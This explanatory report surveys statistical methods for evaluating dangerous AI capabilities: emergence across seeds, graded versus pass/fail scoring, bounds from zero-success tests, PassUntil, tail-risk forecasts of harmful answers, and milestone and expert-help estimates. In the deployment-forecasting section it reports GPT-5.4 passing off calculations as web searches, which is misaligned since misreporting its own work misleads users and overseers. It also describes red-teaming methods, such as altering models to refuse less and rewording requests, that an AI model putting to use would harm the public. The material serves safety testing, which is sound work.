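Studies of model size usually train only one model at each size, so it is unclear how much of a sudden jump in scores is due to chance. The starting values and the order of the training data are random, and are both set by a number called the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to add long numbers, using 200 seeds at each size, and then tested them on numbers longer than any in the training data.

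At many network sizes, the results formed two clusters. Some networks had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, others had not, and few fell in between. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs and the average score mostly increased gradually, but the most common result jumped from the low cluster to the high one.

Suppose, for example, that the chance of a successful run is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four successive sizes. A developer that trains one model at each size could easily see two failures followed by two successes, and conclude that the ability appears at the third size. With different seeds, it might have seen the ability at the first size or only at the fourth. The leap would be real, in that one model has the ability and the previous one doesn't, but the size at which it occurs would depend partly on chance.

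Zhao and colleagues had scored answers by exact match, which might have created the clusters. They therefore tried a graded error score, the loss on the worst token in each answer, averaged across answers. The clusters remained, even though this score has no jump between fail and pass.

Zhao and colleagues found something similar in larger models. Training these hundreds of times would have cost too much, so they took a finished model with about 500 million parameters, replaced part of it with random values, and trained it further on a mixture of news text and exam questions. They repeated this 80 times for each proportion of exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the data, nearly every model scored close to zero. At 10%, the models split into one group near zero and another at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored roughly at the level of guessing or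 better. The split at 10% also appeared in the loss on the exam questions, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the results formed a single cluster.

The two groups differed mostly in whether a model had learned to reply with a valid option, since a model that can't do so scores below random guessing. This is a real difference in behaviour, but it concerns the format of the answer more than knowledge of the subject. Du and colleagues' turning point on exam questions may have a similar cause, but that would not so easily explain why the mathematical problems, which have no answer options, had a turning point at the same loss.

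Other work points towards gradual change. Berti and colleagues describe a re-analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) of public leaderboard results, covering 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. Performance changed continuously with model size on all twelve, without sharp transitions, and on some of the harder benchmarks it declined among the largest models.

This is strong evidence against a universal size at which models acquire an ability, but weaker evidence against leaps in individual models. The leaderboard mixes models whose developers used different data and methods. If each model made its leap at a different size, the average across thousands of them would still rise smoothly, as Zhao and colleagues saw when they averaged across seeds. Du and colleagues showed that model size is also a poor guide to how much a model has learned, so plotting scores against size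 would blur any turning point that depends on loss.

These results suggest that exact-match scoring exaggerated many of the original leaps, especially on tasks with long answers, but doesn't explain all of them. The evidence for genuine leaps comes mainly from small models and simple tasks. Nobody has trained 200 copies of a leading model to see whether the results would form two clusters, and the cost makes it unlikely anyone will. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that a new model lacks an ability because a smaller one trained the same way lacked it.

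### When only the finished task matters

A leap in a pass/fail score may matter even if it comes entirely from the scoring rule. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports Wei's reply to Schaeffer and colleagues that in arithmetic only the right answer counts. Many dangerous tasks are similar. An attack program that needs five correct commands to open a network fails if only four are correct. As p rises from 0.7 to 0.9 in the earlier table, an attacker's success rate more than triples, even though the model's errors decline at an even pace.

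Partial credit can also reward the wrong thing. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which equals 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong, so its edit distance is 1, but it is off by 7,000. An answer of 9699 has three wrong digits but is off by only 25. Neither edit distance nor numerical error is the correct measure in general, because which errors matter depends on how the answer will be used.

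If a harm requires the whole task, the capability threshold should refer to completed tasks, and the pass/fail score is the more direct measure. But the test has to reflect how people would use the system. Exact match allows one attempt with no corrections, while a real user may notice that a command has failed and ask for another. If p is 0.5, a single attempt at a five-token answer succeeds 3% of the time. If the user can detect each mistake and let the model try that token once more, it succeeds 24% of the time. A strict pass/fail score can therefore understate the danger. Testing the model alone can also understate it when a skilled person could finish the model's incomplete work.

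The graded score is more useful before the model can complete the task. A developer that tested the first three models in the earlier table with 100 questions each might see scores of 0%, 3% and 17%. It would learn almost nothing from the 0% about how far that model was from success. But the expected number of errors would fall from 3.5 to 2.5 to 1.5, and the developer could work out that a further drop of one error would raise accuracy to 59%. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend graded scores for such forecasts, and advise anyone who prefers a pass/fail score to collect much more data.

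The forecast fails if one part of the task is a bottleneck. Two models could have the same average edit distance, 1.2 errors in a five-token answer, but complete different shares of answers. One gets every token right 76% of the time, so it completes about 25% of answers. The other gets four of the tokens right 95% of the time and never gets the fifth, so it completes none. If further training raises the second model's success on the missing token to 90%, its average errors fall from 1.2 to 0.3, but its completion rate rises from zero to 73%. A tester can spot the bottleneck by recording which parts fail, and evaluators extend this method to long tasks by scoring milestones. However, this doesn't show when the model will get past the bottleneck.

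Choosing a graded score raises a similar difficulty. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities remain unpredictable in one sense, because Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when. Researchers can often find a measure in hindsight that makes a leap look smooth, but a warning system needs that measure in advance.

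A graded score can also put a tighter upper limit on a model's success probability than a pass/fail score, but only with an extra assumption. Suppose a model attempts 100 five-token answers, completes none, and gets 30% of the individual tokens right. With 95% confidence, the pass/fail result alone puts the model's success probability below about 3%, the detection limit of a 100-task test. The graded result covers 500 tokens and puts the per-token accuracy below about 0.33. If token errors are independent, the success probability is then below 0.33^5, or about 0.4%, roughly seven times lower than the pass/fail limit.

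That tighter limit is unreliable unless the tester has checked the assumption. If errors cluster, the true rate could still be as high as the 3% limit from the pass/fail result. The tester can check by comparing p^L with measured accuracy for stronger models or on easier versions of the task, where successes are common enough to count. Alternatively, the tester can skip the formula, run the system thousands of times and count its rare successes. Without one of these checks, a low graded score can't rule out a dangerous capability, although a rising score is still a good reason to test more often.

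## Estimating success rates close to zero

The most direct way to measure a very low success rate is to let the system try the task thousands of times and count the successes. Often there are none. This doesn't prove that the system can't do the task, but it limits how high the success probability could plausibly be.

### What a test with no successes rules out

Suppose a system has a success probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails all n of them is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still compatible with a clean result, the tester sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

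(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value is the 95% upper bound. If the true p were any higher, more than 95% of such tests would have had at least one success.

| Attempts, all of them failures | 95% upper bound on p | Expected successes in a million attempts at that p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |

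With more than about 30 attempts, the bound is close to 3/n, so lowering it tenfold takes ten times as many attempts. A tester would need about three million failures in a row to show that p is below one in a million.

The chance that p lies below the bound depends on what the tester knew beforehand as well as on the test results, so it need not be 95%. If a closely related system can already do the task, 100 failures are less reassuring than 100 failures from a much weaker system.

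The same calculation shows what a user could achieve after release. A system with a 0.3% chance of success per attempt has a 95% chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts (1 − 0.997^1,000). Yet a developer who tested it with 100 attempts would have seen no successes about three times in four. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example at the scale of a public service. If a model receives a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, it will produce one such answer a day on average. About 37% of days would still pass without one.

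### When attempts are not independent

The formula can be badly wrong if the success probability varies between tasks, as it did for one of the two agents that averaged 15% on the practice networks. If a system averages 0.3% because it has a 0.6% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest, a user who makes 1,000 attempts at one randomly chosen task will succeed about 50% of the time, not the 95% that the formula gives. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, a paper on models that reason under a limit on output length, makes the general point that putting the average probability into the formula can overstate the chance of at least one success. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* by applying the formula to each task separately and averaging the results.

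Variation between tasks also weakens the evidence from a test with no successes. If a developer records 1,000 failures by making 50 attempts at each of 20 tasks, the 0.3% bound applies only to those 20 tasks. For the wider pool of tasks, the detection limit is still 14%, the same as for any test with 20 tasks.

If users revise their requests after each failure, a formula based on fresh attempts will understate the risk. Kazdan and colleagues exclude such revisions from their forecasts. The formula will overstate the risk if a model always picks its most probable next token, because the model will usually repeat the same answer, so a thousand attempts reveal no more than one.

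### Sampling until a success

A tester who fixes the number of attempts in advance will waste many of them on easy tasks and make too few on hard ones. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, propose a method called PassUntil that lets the results decide when to stop:

1. The model generates an answer to a task, and a program checks it immediately.
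2. The model keeps trying until r answers have passed, where r is usually 1 or 2.
3. The tester records the total number of attempts, K, and estimates the success probability as r/K.
4. If the model reaches a cap, usually 100,000 attempts, the tester stops anyway.

The estimate r/K is the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the value of p that makes the observed result most probable. The probability of needing exactly K attempts to get r passes is proportional to p^r × (1 − p)^(K − r), because the attempts include r passes and K − r failures. The logarithm of this expression is highest where its slope is zero:

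r/p − (K − r)/(1 − p) = 0

Solving for p gives r/K.

If the true success probability is 1 in 10,000, PassUntil needs an average of 10,000 attempts for one pass and 20,000 for two. If testing stops at the first pass (r = 1), 90% of estimates would fall between about 0.003% and 0.2%, a nearly sixtyfold range. The average estimate would be about nine times too high, because an occasional early success makes 1/K very large. Averaging over many tasks doesn't remove this bias, but a tester can remove it by waiting for at least two passes and using (r − 1)/(K − 1) as the estimate. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value would take about 100 passes, or a million attempts.

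The "infinite resolution" in the paper's title assumes unlimited compute. With a cap of 100,000 samples, the detection limit for a single task is about 0.003%, and a model with a true success rate of 1 in 100,000 will have no passes 37% of the time. PassUntil greatly lowers the detection limit, but with only one or two passes it can't reliably distinguish a success rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 5,000.

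It also suits some tasks much better than others. Hu and colleagues used short problems that a computer could grade quickly, but still lowered the cap to 10,000 attempts for programming. If an agent needs an hour for each attempt at breaking into a practice network, 10,000 attempts will take 10,000 hours.

### Forecasting a larger model from rare successes

Hu and colleagues wanted to know whether successes too rare for an ordinary test could predict how well a larger model would do. Like Schaeffer and colleagues in their argument about metrics, they assume that a model's loss falls as a power law when the model grows. If the loss on a correct answer can eventually fall to zero, and falls at the same rate for every token, the score on a task with N parameters is:

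score = e^(−c × N^(−α))

Here c and α are positive constants that the researchers estimate from the data. Taking logarithms twice turns the curve into a straight line:

log(−log score) = log c − α log N

Suppose that −log score falls by 30% each time a model doubles in size. Five models, each twice the size of the one before, might then score 0.001%, 0.03%, 0.4%, 2% and 6%. A tester who made 100 attempts with each would usually record zero for the first three, and the ability would seem to appear suddenly at the fourth. With enough attempts to measure the first three scores, the tester could have fitted a line to them and predicted the other two.

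To test this, the researchers trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on program code and the other on a mixture of code and text. The tasks were HumanEval (a set of 164 programming problems), questions about dates, and a game in which the model identifies a film from a row of emojis. Some of the smaller models had success rates of around 1 in 100,000, and success rates rose steadily with model size. On all three tasks, the points lay close to a straight line.

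The researchers then used models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the largest model's score. One forecast fitted a single line to the average score. Another treated each problem separately, because success rates improved much faster on some problems than on others. On an easy programming problem, the success rate rose from 0.4% for the smallest model to 80% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On a hard one, the three smallest models never succeeded and the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached only 0.8%. Where successes were too scarce to fit a line, the researchers based the estimate partly on the model's loss on the correct answer.

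| Task and model series | Actual score of the largest model | Forecast from the average | Forecast problem by problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, series 1 | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.987% |
| Programming, series 2 | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Dates, series 2 | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Films, series 2 | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's best-known result is the first row, where the problem-by-problem forecast was within 0.05% of the actual score in relative terms. The other three problem-by-problem forecasts missed by about 2%, 3% and 19%, and the simpler method did better on the film task. The largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next one down, and Hu and colleagues did not test the method on models of 10 billion parameters or more. The experiment is good evidence that very low scores contain usable information, but weak evidence that they can predict a much larger model's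 performance.

Some tasks did not follow the line. The researchers tried eight exercises in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from four examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, performance improved faster among larger models than the smaller models' results had suggested, so a straight-line forecast would have been too low, which is the dangerous direction for an error. On the other three, at least one of the smallest models had no successes in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge the shape of the curve.

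Hu and colleagues show mathematically that tasks with several steps should bend the line the other way, so multi-step reasoning can't explain this acceleration. They suggest that a model contains several mechanisms for solving the same task, and that one that improves quickly as the model grows eventually overtakes the others. A curve based on two such mechanisms fitted the results better than the straight line. However, the curve has twice as many adjustable constants, so it was likely to fit better anyway, and the researchers describe their check as superficial.

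PassUntil also fails when guessing earns points. On a question with four options, a model with no knowledge passes after about four attempts, and the estimate settles around 25%. If a little real ability raised the true rate to 25.001%, a tester would need about 15 billion attempts to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Where guessing scores zero, about 160,000 attempts give the same chance of detecting a success rate of 0.001%.

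Lucky guesses can affect open-ended questions too. The researchers removed nine of the 50 film questions because the titles were common words, such as "It", which even a small model might produce by chance. At success rates this low, grading errors matter just as much. If a grader wrongly passes one answer in 10,000, its mistakes will outnumber the real successes of a model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts.

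### From a small test to deployment scale

PassUntil extrapolates from small models to larger ones. Since 2025, several groups have instead tried to use a small test of one model to predict its behavior over the much larger number of attempts it will face in use. Most of this work concerns harmful answers that a model's training discourages, rather than tasks the model lacks the skill to complete.

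Kazdan and colleagues estimate how success probabilities vary across a set of problems. They assume that the probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and choose the curve that best fits the number of successes on each problem. They use it to calculate the average chance of at least one success in k attempts. When k is large, this average depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve near zero, since a model that solves a problem 25% of the time is almost certain to solve it within 1,000 attempts. They therefore make most of their attempts on the hardest problems.

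They tested the method on programming, mathematics and harmful requests, using 10,000 recorded attempts per problem as the reference. With an average of one to 100 attempts per problem, they predicted success over as many as 1,000 attempts more accurately than two older methods did. One of these, which extends a power law, often predicted success rates above 100%. The reference data could not measure success probabilities below about 1 in 10,000, so the method's accuracy below that level is unknown.

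Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, look at the most dangerous queries instead of the average one. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model gives the harmful answer. They keep the ten highest values and transform each into a score, −log(−log p), which is the quantity Hu and colleagues plotted with its sign reversed. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other rare extremes, suggests that among the highest scores the following relationship should hold approximately:

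log(share of queries above a given score) = a × score + b

The researchers fit a and b and extend the line to rarer queries. Suppose that one query in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of producing the harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. The line then predicts about 0.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and 2% for the worst in 100,000. To get the total risk from n queries, the researchers multiply together the chances that each one fails and subtract the product from 1:

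total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

In their main test, they asked Claude models from 2024 for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method, so they tended to err on the side of caution. However, the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by far more than a factor of ten.

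The researchers also obtained these results under favourable conditions. The test and deployment queries came from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt. To save compute, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, although a model could express the same instructions in many ways.

Another approach, called importance sampling, makes the rare event common and then corrects for the change. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it refuses less often, and collect answers from the altered model. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and each of those answers is 2,000 times less likely from the original, the original's rate is 0.01%. In 500 attempts, the altered model would give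 about 100 harmful answers, whereas the original would probably give none.

On five openly available models, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer attempts than ordinary sampling to match its results. The experiments also showed that a single attempt can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave only its most probable answer, but it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. Small changes in wording also mattered. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated rate for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% under the most harmful of 25 rewordings. The lower figure is uncertain because 10,000 ordinary samples can't confirm a rate that small.

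*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar method against known probabilities as low as one in a billion. The method adjusts the model's weights to make the event more common, then applies the same correction. For events rarer than one in 10 million on GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, 95% of estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth on average. The main danger is that the altered model may produce the event in only some of the ways the original could. The estimate will then usually be too low, and the sample may show no sign of the error.

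Importance sampling may be less useful for dangerous capabilities than for suppressed behaviour. Reducing refusals makes a model more willing to answer, but it doesn't give the model a skill it lacks. If no available alteration makes the model succeed more often, the tester still has to count rare successes.

All of these checks used simulated deployments or known probabilities. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts with real use. The OpenAI researchers took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. After release, they measured the same kinds of misbehaviour in actual conversations. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. The researchers predicted that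 the model would pass off calculations as web searches 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, but it did so 35.2 times. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which a larger sample would not have corrected.

For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But they did better on eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half, where a forecast is most useful.

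Replaying conversations has the same detection limit as any other method that counts failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations likely to cause trouble and correcting for the imbalance. But they warn that this may not be enough if a new model can do things its predecessor could not, because the old conversations may contain no requests that would reveal the new abilities.

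## Measuring partial progress on tasks a model fails

When each attempt takes an agent an hour or more, testers can't run the thousands of attempts needed to count rare successes, and on a hard task the agent may fail every time. Testers can still give partial credit for the steps it completed, or use those steps to estimate how likely it is to complete the whole task.

### Partial credit

The simplest partial score is the share of steps completed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) refines this by weighting each subtask by importance and adding up the weights of the subtasks completed. It uses this total as the main score when consistent success is close to zero.

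To score partial progress by checkpoints, evaluators first have to define the checkpoints. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) takes them from published solutions to capture-the-flag puzzles and scores a model by the number it passes. Typical checkpoints are identifying a service on the target machine, recovering a password and gaining initial access. These checkpoints have a natural order because each puzzle has a single route to the flag, whereas real networks may have several ways in.

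Testers also have to decide how to score a half-finished step. *MemoryArena* (2026) reports two scores for this reason. For a subtask with several requirements, such as one part of a group's travel plan, the strict score gives credit only if the agent meets all of them, while the soft score gives credit for the share the agent meets.

Agents can also undo their own work. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) recalculates progress after every step, so the score falls if an agent overwrites a correct entry or leaves the right page. If an agent reaches full progress and still fails the task, a reviewer can check whether the agent spoiled its finished work or the automatic grader made a mistake.

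These choices can change the result enormously. Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, gave agents 110 office tasks, such as researching a topic on the web and turning the findings into slides. They divided each task into checkpoints and each checkpoint into smaller steps, 2,716 in all. The best agent, Perplexity's Comet browser running Claude Opus 4.7, received these scores for the same work:

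| Score | What earns credit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | A task with every step right | 2.7% |
| Successful checkpoints | A checkpoint with every step right | 35.4% |
| Step fraction | Each right step, as a share of all steps in the task | 64.7% |
| Checkpoint fraction | The share of right steps in each checkpoint, averaged over checkpoints | 70.0% |

The partial scores separated agents that had the same success rate. The other six combinations of model and software completed no tasks, but their step fractions ranged from 14% to 47%. However, a high partial score did not mean the work was nearly usable. One set of slides had 59% of its steps right but was too jumbled to present. The share of its checkpoints that were fully correct, only 14%, describes its quality better.

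A low score on a late step can also mislead, because the agent may never have reached that step. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) found this when it tested whether security agents could reuse something they had obtained earlier in a task. Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at this mostly because it had failed to obtain anything to reuse. To measure the later skill, a tester has to count only the runs that reached that step, or start the agent there.

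### Multiplying milestones

In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this idea to estimate an agent's chance of completing a task that it had failed in every run. In a talk, *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Phuong explained that when a model fails an evaluation, developers want to know how soon a later model will pass and trigger new safeguards. She hoped for a "relatively continuous measure" that researchers could plot over time to forecast when that would happen.

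The measure is the number of bits of help an agent needs to complete the task. A success probability of p corresponds to −log₂ p bits, so a 1-in-2 chance is one bit and a 1-in-1,024 chance is ten. Three successive models might need 20, 15 and 10 bits. Even the third would have only a 9% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 runs, so all three would probably score zero on a pass/fail test, but the number of bits would show steady progress.

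The researchers begin with ordinary runs of the whole task. If none succeeds, they divide the task into milestones, which are subtasks that the agent must complete in a fixed order. They then start the agent at the beginning of each milestone, as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and count how often it passes. The chance of completing the task is the product of the pass rates:

P(task) = P(milestone 1) × P(milestone 2, given 1) × … × P(milestone n, given n − 1)

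*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) examined how well this works. Testing each milestone separately wastes fewer attempts than running the whole task. If a task has two milestones and the agent passes each 1 time in 20, it completes the whole task 1 time in 400. In 100 complete runs, about 95 would fail at the first milestone and provide no information about the second. The tester would have a 78% chance of seeing no successes, and a single success would give an estimate of 1%, four times the true rate.

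With milestones, the tester makes 100 attempts at the first half of the task and 100 at the second. This costs about as much as 100 complete runs if the tester can stop each attempt once the agent has passed or failed the milestone. The agent would pass each half about five times, and 5% × 5% gives 0.25%, the correct success rate for the whole task. The variance of this estimate is about 9.5 times lower than with 100 complete runs, so the standard error falls from 0.5 to 0.16 percentage points.

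Højmark and colleagues show that this advantage is general. With N attempts at each milestone, and pass rates p₁ to pₙ that multiply to p, the variance of the estimated success rate is approximately:

variance = p² × [(1/p₁ − 1) + … + (1/pₙ − 1)] / N

This variance is never larger than p(1 − p)/N, the variance with N complete runs, and the gap widens as success becomes rarer. Adding milestones lowers the variance further, but each one helps less than the last. If the agent's 1-in-400 chance of success came from four equally hard milestones, the variance would be about 27 times lower than with complete runs. It would be 43 times lower with eight milestones and 53 times lower with sixteen.

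### When the agent takes another route

To check whether the method's estimates were accurate as well as precise, Højmark and colleagues chose ten tasks on which complete runs succeeded often enough to measure the success rate directly. The tasks involved running code, solving puzzles and doing calculations, and each had two to eight milestones. GPT-4o attempted most of the tasks, and the weaker GPT-3.5 attempted the rest. The models made 100 complete runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone. After the first milestone, each attempt continued from one of the model's own successful attempts at the previous milestone.

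The researchers graded the complete runs in two ways. Under the strict rule, a run succeeded only if the model submitted the right result for every milestone in the right order, as the method assumes. Under the other rule, only the final answer counted. Five of the tasks show the pattern:

| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper end of the estimate's range | Complete runs, strict rule | Complete runs, final answer only |
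|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program, run it and modify it again | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Work out who gave no Secret Santa gift | 32% | 40% | 38% | 48% |
| Follow a trail of puzzles through folders | 39% | 48% | 46% | 79% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 56% | 65% | 58% | 91% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 95% | 97% | 96% | 96% |

Under the strict rule, the measured rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on only one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, it fell outside on seven, each time above the interval, so the method underestimated the model on those tasks. Two of these misses were by less than two percentage points and could be noise in the 100 complete runs, but the misses on the puzzle trail and the freon calculation were far too large to be noise.

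The method went wrong because it counts only one way of completing the task. A model may do the steps in a different order, such as by starting with a different bug when fixing a large program. It may skip a step or guess its result. One task had a step with 12 possible answers, so a model that couldn't solve it could still guess correctly and continue 1 time in 12. A model may also find an approach the testers hadn't thought of. On a question about how long a runner would take to cover the distance to the Moon, the testers expected a speed in kilometres per hour, but a model worked in marathons per hour. Sometimes a model completes a step without submitting the result in the required form.

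The starting point of each milestone is another source of error. In the program-modification task, the model passed the first milestone only seven times in 100, and its poor solutions made the second milestone harder. This seems to be why the estimate was too low even under the strict rule. When the researchers started the second milestone from a solution written by a person, the estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%, above the 1% the model achieved in complete runs.

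The ten tasks are a small sample, and the models could already do most of them fairly often. The method is meant for tasks with much lower success rates, where its accuracy is hard to check. There is little reason to expect it to do better on those tasks, because Højmark and colleagues chose tasks whose steps depended closely on one another, which should have favoured the method, and harder tasks can usually be solved in more ways. The method suits a task such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, where the agent has to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address, and has little choice about the order.

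This error is dangerous for safety decisions because it understates what a model can do. If the pass rates are accurate, their product is the chance of success by one route, and the total chance is at least that high. A developer can therefore use a high milestone estimate as evidence that a model is dangerous, but can't use a low one to rule the danger out.

### Expert help in bits

If the agent never passes a milestone, the product is zero and says nothing about how close it came. In that case, Phuong and colleagues have a human expert help it. At each step the agent generates N possible continuations, and the testers sort them by the probability that the model gave them. The expert reads down the list, picks the first one that would make progress, and the agent carries on from there. If the expert picks the continuation in place i, the help costs:

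log₂(i(i + 1)) bits

| Place of the chosen continuation | Help in bits | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1 in 6 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 1 in 12 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 1 in 110 |

The formula comes from information theory, in which naming an outcome of probability q takes −log₂ q bits. The researchers assumed that the first useful continuation is in place i with probability 1/(i(i + 1)). These probabilities add up to 1 and fall as i grows, so an expert who has to search further down the list is counted as providing more help. Other sequences would also meet these conditions. For example, if the probability halved at each place, the tenth continuation would count as 10 bits of help instead of 6.8.

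Bits from different steps add, so the matching probabilities multiply. For example, an agent might pass its first milestone half the time and never pass the second by itself. The expert helps it through the second in three steps, picking the first, third and first continuations. The total is 1 bit for the first milestone plus 1 + 3.6 + 1 bits for the second, or 6.6 bits, equivalent to a success probability of 1 in 96.

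Højmark and colleagues tested this on the same ten tasks, with 16 continuations at each step and three runs per task. The estimates were far too low and had little relation to the true rates. For example, the estimate for the freon calculation was 0.2%, but the model reached the right answer in 91% of complete runs. The researchers had left out runs that failed even with help, which can only have raised the estimates.

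The main fault is that the method adds one bit for even the easiest step. If all 16 continuations would make progress, the expert picks the first, and the formula still halves the estimated chance of success. The number-doubling task had eight easy steps, so the method reported eight bits, or a 0.4% chance of success, for a task that the model completed 96% of the time. In terms of the importance sampling described earlier, the method corrects for the expert's influence with a fixed weight of at most one half, but the right weight for an easy step is close to 1.

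Højmark and colleagues argue that no formula for converting bits into probabilities could fix this. Adding a trivial final step to an easy task, such as printing "hello world", raises its bit count by one without making it harder. Ten such steps would lower the estimated success probability about a thousandfold. With enough of them, the easy task would need as many bits as a very hard one, so any formula would give both tasks the same estimated success rate, even though their actual rates are very different.

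For this reason, the bits can't be read as a probability, but Phuong's plan to follow one task over time might still work. Trivial steps add the same number of bits for every model, so a falling total could still show progress, but only if successive models divide the task into similar steps. A model that wrote a whole program in one step would need fewer bits than one that wrote it line by line, even if both were equally likely to get it right. The total also depends on which continuation the expert thinks will work.

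It may be better to ask the expert how many of the continuations would make progress. If nine out of ten would, the step counts as 90% instead of 50%. In an early trial on the same ten tasks, this method gave 98% for doubling the number, close to the true 96%, but only 24% for the freon calculation. The method assumes that an agent never recovers from a continuation that the expert rejects, which becomes less plausible as agents get better at correcting their own mistakes.

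When the agent fails a task even with an expert's choices, Phuong and colleagues use a solution written by a person. They calculate the probability that the model would produce exactly that text by multiplying the probabilities it gives to each token. This method always produces an estimate, but usually a tiny one. If a solution has 200 tokens and the model gives each a 90% chance, the product is less than one in a billion. The model might still solve the task easily in its own words, so the result is a lower bound on its success probability and may be many orders of magnitude below the true value.

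### When every milestone attempt fails

A model can fail every milestone in a task. In DeepMind's 2024 evaluations, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided attempts at every one of the four milestones in a task called "Implement paper". DeepMind calculated that the chance of completing the task in one run was below 1 in 2,700. But a user who wants the task done will try more than once, and may be able to save the agent's progress between attempts.

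*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many attempts an agent with this record could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. An attempt is one try at one milestone, not at the whole task. The agent could make 185 attempts if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps the milestones it has already passed.

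The calculation starts from the highest pass rates that are still compatible with forty failures. By the same reasoning as for a single task with no successes, and taking the four milestones to be equally hard:

(1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025

This gives p = 8.8% for each milestone. The chance of passing all four in a row is p⁴, or about 1 in 16,600.

If every failure resets the task, the agent needs four successes in a row. In B attempts, such a run can start in at most B − 3 places, so the chance of completing the task is at most (B − 3) × p⁴. This bound stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. It slightly overestimates the chance, because a completing run can begin only when the agent is back at the first milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues raised the limit to 185 attempts with a computer search over all combinations of pass rates that fit the record.

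If the agent keeps its progress, the four successes can come on any of its attempts. With an 8.8% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least four successes is about 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven, so the limit is ten. An agent with these pass rates would almost certainly finish in 185 attempts.

Most real tasks are probably somewhere in between. An intruder who trips an alarm may lose all access to a network, while a programmer can usually save a working file and return to it. Saving progress once can give most of the benefit. By the same kind of counting, a single save point after the second milestone would cut the limit from 169 attempts to about 20.

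When an agent's chance of completing a task is small, doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles that chance if every failure resets the task. If the agent keeps all its progress on a four-milestone task, doubling the attempts multiplies the chance by up to 16. To show that an agent has at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of completing a four-milestone task in a million attempts, a tester would need about 1,200 failures if every failure resets the task, and about 16 million if none does. A developer who reports a test with no successes therefore also has to say how much progress a real user would lose after a failed attempt.

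All these limits depend on the assumption that, at every point in real use, the agent's chance of passing a milestone is no higher than it was from the prepared starting point. The test cannot check this assumption, which could be false if the agent sets up its own work in a way that suits it better than the testers' version, or if it learns from its failures. The calculation also requires that the agent cannot reach the goal by another route or skip a milestone. These conditions failed when Højmark and colleagues counted only final answers.

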